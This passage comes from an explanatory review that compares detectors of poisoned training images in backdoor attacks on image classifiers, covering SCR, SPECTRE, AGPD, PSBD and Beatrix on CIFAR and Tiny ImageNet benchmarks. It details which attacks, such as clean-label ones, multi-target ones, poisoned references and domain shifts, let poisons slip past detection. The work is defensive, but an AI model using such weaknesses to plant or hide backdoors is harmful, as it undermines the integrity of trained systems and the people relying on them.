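where m and σ are the average and standard deviation of those scores. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution and grows when there are too few images to estimate σ well. With 30 clean images, the threshold is 2.5 standard deviations above the average. With ten it is 3.0, with five it is 4.1, and with three it is 8.0, so a very small reference set lets more poisons pass. When Yang and colleagues varied the number from 3 to 50 per class, the TPR mostly levelled off at around 30, while adding more images continued to lower the FPR.

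Replacing the mixture with the single closest clean image reduced the average TPR on CIFAR-10 from 99.7% to 18%. Scoring images by the length of the remainder, regardless of its direction, reduced the same average to 70%.

### The other detectors

Among SCR's competitors, SCAn flags classes whose features are much better described by two groups than by one. Beatrix compares how features occur together in suspect images and in clean ones.

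*Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* presents AGPD, which calculates how small changes in the model's internal features would affect an image's score for its given label. The direction of this gradient tends to differ between poisoned and clean images of the same class. AGPD looks for classes where the directions are widely spread, then removes the images whose direction is far from that of a clean reference image.

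Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *PSBD*, switch off random parts of the trained model, a technique called dropout, and measure

drop = confidence of the full model − average confidence with dropout.

The model usually stays confident about poisoned images but becomes much less confident about clean ones. PSBD flags an image if its drop in confidence is below the 25th percentile for clean reference images, so the method inevitably produces many false alarms.

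Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization*, changed how the model is trained instead of how it is searched. They found that detectors do better when the trigger has a stronger effect on the neurons that carry the backdoor (the correlation was 0.71). They therefore look for model parameters θ that

minimise the largest value of L(θ + ε) over all small changes ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ.

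In their tests, this strengthened the trigger's effect on those neurons. SAM-Beatrix is Beatrix applied to a model trained this way.

### Average results

Yang and colleagues tested twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, eight dirty-label and four clean-label. They used only nine on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, because three clean-label attacks did not reach an ASR of 80% there. Most poison rates were 1% or 5%, and the lowest was 0.1%. They gave each detector that uses clean images 30 per class. The table shows the average TPR and FPR over ten runs. The last column shows how many of the 30 tests had a TPR of at least 80%, the researchers' standard for success.

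| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Successful tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 99.71% / 1.96% | 99.87% / 0.43% | 99.81% / 0.23% | 30 |
| SPECTRE | 85.95% / 3.09% | 65.58% / 0.59% | 66.13% / 0.29% | 19 |
| SAM-Beatrix | 83.17% / 5.01% | 68.82% / 5.05% | 77.82% / 5.04% | 16 |
| Beatrix | 81.17% / 3.88% | 37.40% / 3.73% | 53.73% / 10.55% | 14 |
| Confusion Training | 80.27% / 2.84% | 61.95% / 1.31% | 87.00% / 1.23% | 23 |
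| PSBD | 74.07% / 19.94% | 54.76% / 2.46% | 53.02% / 4.08% | 18 |
| AGPD | 71.19% / 4.08% | 43.32% / 0.18% | 63.93% / 15.77% | 18 |
| FLARE | 41.25% / 10.25% | 52.69% / 1.08% | 33.26% / 0.25% | 13 |
| SCAn | 39.99% / 0.00% | 65.91% / 0.00% | 65.73% / 0.00% | 17 |

SAM-Beatrix's false positive rate was between 5.00% and 5.07% in every test. A threshold estimated from 300 clean images would not normally give a rate that close to 5% each time, so the researchers may have set the threshold using the true labels.

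A clean reference set isn't enough by itself, since six of the seven detectors that had one failed in at least seven tests. The comparison provides less evidence about detectors that work without clean data, because it includes only two of them and leaves out others, such as Telltale.

### How much the results vary by attack

Few of the individual results are close to the averages. This table shows the TPR for six of the twelve attacks on CIFAR-10. BAAT's trigger is a change to the image's content, and COMBAT trains a network to generate triggers.

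| Attack | SCR | SPECTRE | Confusion Training | AGPD | PSBD | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended (1%) | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 97.8% | 91.8% | 97.8% |
| BadNets (1%) | 98.2% | 94.8% | 95.2% | 70.8% | 100% | 7.0% |
| BPP (1%) | 100% | 98.0% | 0% | 97.0% | 96.8% | 2.0% |
| WaNet (5%) | 99.9% | 53.6% | 96.8% | 99.2% | 99.0% | 1.4% |
| BAAT (1%, clean-label) | 100% | 97.0% | 100% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
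| COMBAT (5%, clean-label) | 99.96% | 37.5% | 90.8% | 0% | 14.1% | 0.2% |

Confusion Training, which uses random labels to make the model forget the genuine classes, averaged 80% on CIFAR-10, scoring above 82% on ten attacks and zero on the other two. It flags images only in classes it suspects, so it misses every poison if it picks the wrong class. SCAn has the same weakness. It failed to identify the target class in seven of the twelve attacks, but found at least 90% of the poisons in the other five with no false alarms.

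The mix of attacks also explains much of the gap between these results and earlier ones. In their original papers, AGPD averaged a TPR of 96.7% on CIFAR-10 and PSBD averaged 99.4%. In this comparison, they averaged 94% and 97% on the eight dirty-label attacks. Their overall averages were much lower because AGPD found nothing in three of the four clean-label attacks, and PSBD found less than 15% of the poisons in three of them.

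FLARE's results are harder to explain because Hou and colleagues had found it effective against 22 attacks. Low poison rates may be the main reason, as they may have been in the SAGE experiments.

### SPECTRE had extra information

SPECTRE rescales a class's features and then looks for outliers. Yang and colleagues gave it the target class and the number of poisoned images, information a real auditor wouldn't have. SPECTRE then flagged that number of images, so it raised one false alarm for every poisoned image it missed.

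This lets readers check the published figures. Against COMBAT, SPECTRE missed 1,562 of 2,500 poisons, so it must have flagged 1,562 of the 47,500 clean images, a false positive rate (FPR) of 3.29%. The published rate is 32.90%, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point. Correcting it would lower SPECTRE's average FPR on CIFAR-10 from 3.09% to about 0.6%.

The extra information also makes some of SPECTRE's results look better than they are. A CIFAR-100 class has only 500 clean images, and when an attacker poisons 5% of the dataset, the target class also contains 2,500 poisons. An auditor who picked 2,500 images at random from that class would find 83% of the poisons. SPECTRE found 82% to 83% in the three attacks at this rate, and these results count as successes in the table above. At a poison rate of 1%, poisons make up half of the class, and SPECTRE found only 17% to 27% of them in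 three of the four attacks.

Methods based on robust statistics assume that most of the data is clean. In seven tests, the poisons were half or more of the target class, so the clean images could look like the outliers. SCR found at least 99.4% of the poisons in all seven, because its references show what clean images look like even when clean images are a minority. This is the clearest advantage of having a clean set in the comparison.

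### SCR's false alarms

SCR flagged no images in the three datasets when they contained no poison, whereas most detectors tested on clean data flag hundreds or more. This result comes from SCR's class screen. When Yang and colleagues removed the screen and scored every class of the poisoned datasets, the FPR rose to between 47% and 63%.

The threshold should flag only about one clean image in a hundred, so an FPR of around 50% is a serious error. The researchers explain that SCR chooses the direction u to fit the suspect images, so the remainders of those images extend further in that direction than the references' remainders do, even in a clean class. In conformal prediction terms, the reference scores and the clean suspect scores are no longer exchangeable.

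The screen mostly confines this error to the target class but doesn't correct it there. On CIFAR-100, SCR's average FPR of 0.43% means it wrongly flags about 210 clean images. If they all belong to the target class, SCR discards around 40% of that class's clean images. Under the same assumption, it discarded about 490 of 500 against TaCT, an attack that works only on images from one class. On Tiny ImageNet, the false alarms for TaCT outnumbered the 500 images in a class, so SCR must also have flagged some from another class.

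The retraining results suggest that this loss is tolerable on these benchmarks. After the researchers removed the flagged images and retrained, the average attack success rate was below 1% on every dataset. Compared with removing exactly the poisoned images, overall accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points, but accuracy on the target class was 2.3 to 3.6 points lower. Removing the same number of images from each class at random left an attack success rate of 60% to 94%.

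### The cost and quality of the references

For SCR, someone has to find and label 30 clean images per class, which means 300 for CIFAR-10, 3,000 for CIFAR-100 and 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet. AGPD can use far fewer. In its own tests, its TPR stayed above 90% against many attacks with one clean image per class, although more images reduced the FPR.

In SCR's main experiments, the references were clean and came from the same dataset as the suspect images. A poisoned reference would weaken the method because the mixture could reproduce part of the trigger. In the invented example, suppose a poisoned sign with features (5, 5) gets into the reference set. The remainders of the two poisoned suspects, which were both (0, 5), become (−1.5, 1.5) and (1, 1), so they are much shorter and no longer point in the same direction.

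References from another source could cause SCR to miss a whole attack without raising a false alarm. For example, if the shift has a strength of about 0.10 in the clean classes, with a MAD of 0.01, and 0.50 in the poisoned class, the poisoned class has a Z of 40. If a different camera raises the strengths in the clean classes to about 0.40, with a MAD of 0.05, and the strength in the poisoned class to 0.60, the poisoned class has a Z of only 4, and SCR would skip it.

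In one mild test of this kind, AGPD's TPR remained high when its ten references per class came from CIFAR-5m, a collection of artificial images in CIFAR-10's classes. These images closely resemble CIFAR-10, so the result doesn't show that AGPD could handle a wider domain gap.

### Attacks outside the comparison

All of the attacks in the comparison have a single target class, which suits SCR because it screens for a few classes that stand out from the rest. If an attacker targeted every class, the median shift would rise too, and perhaps no class would stand out. Yang and colleagues leave attacks with several targets to future work. AGPD's designers tested five attacks with five target classes each, and AGPD found 97% of the poisons on average with an FPR of 0.06%, while SCAn found none.

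Yang and colleagues also ran the comparison themselves, and the designers of a method usually know how to get the best results from it. Independent tests could give a different ranking, as they did for ASSET. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a clean-label attack outside this comparison that defeated PoisonSpot, Beatrix and FREAK, although all three had clean samples.

The table lists what each detector required in the SCR comparison. All nine also need a model trained on the suspect data.

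| Detector | Clean images per class | Labels for the clean images | Special training | Amount of poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 30 | Needed | None | Not needed |
| SCAn | 30 | Needed | None | Not needed |
| Beatrix | 30 | Needed | None | Not needed |
| SAM-Beatrix | 30 | Needed | Sharpness-aware minimisation | Not needed |
| AGPD | 30 | Needed | None | Not needed |
| PSBD | 30 | Not needed | None | Not needed |
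| Confusion Training | 30 | Not needed | Several rounds with random labels | Not needed |
| SPECTRE | None | – | None | Given, along with the target class |
| FLARE | None | – | None | Not needed |
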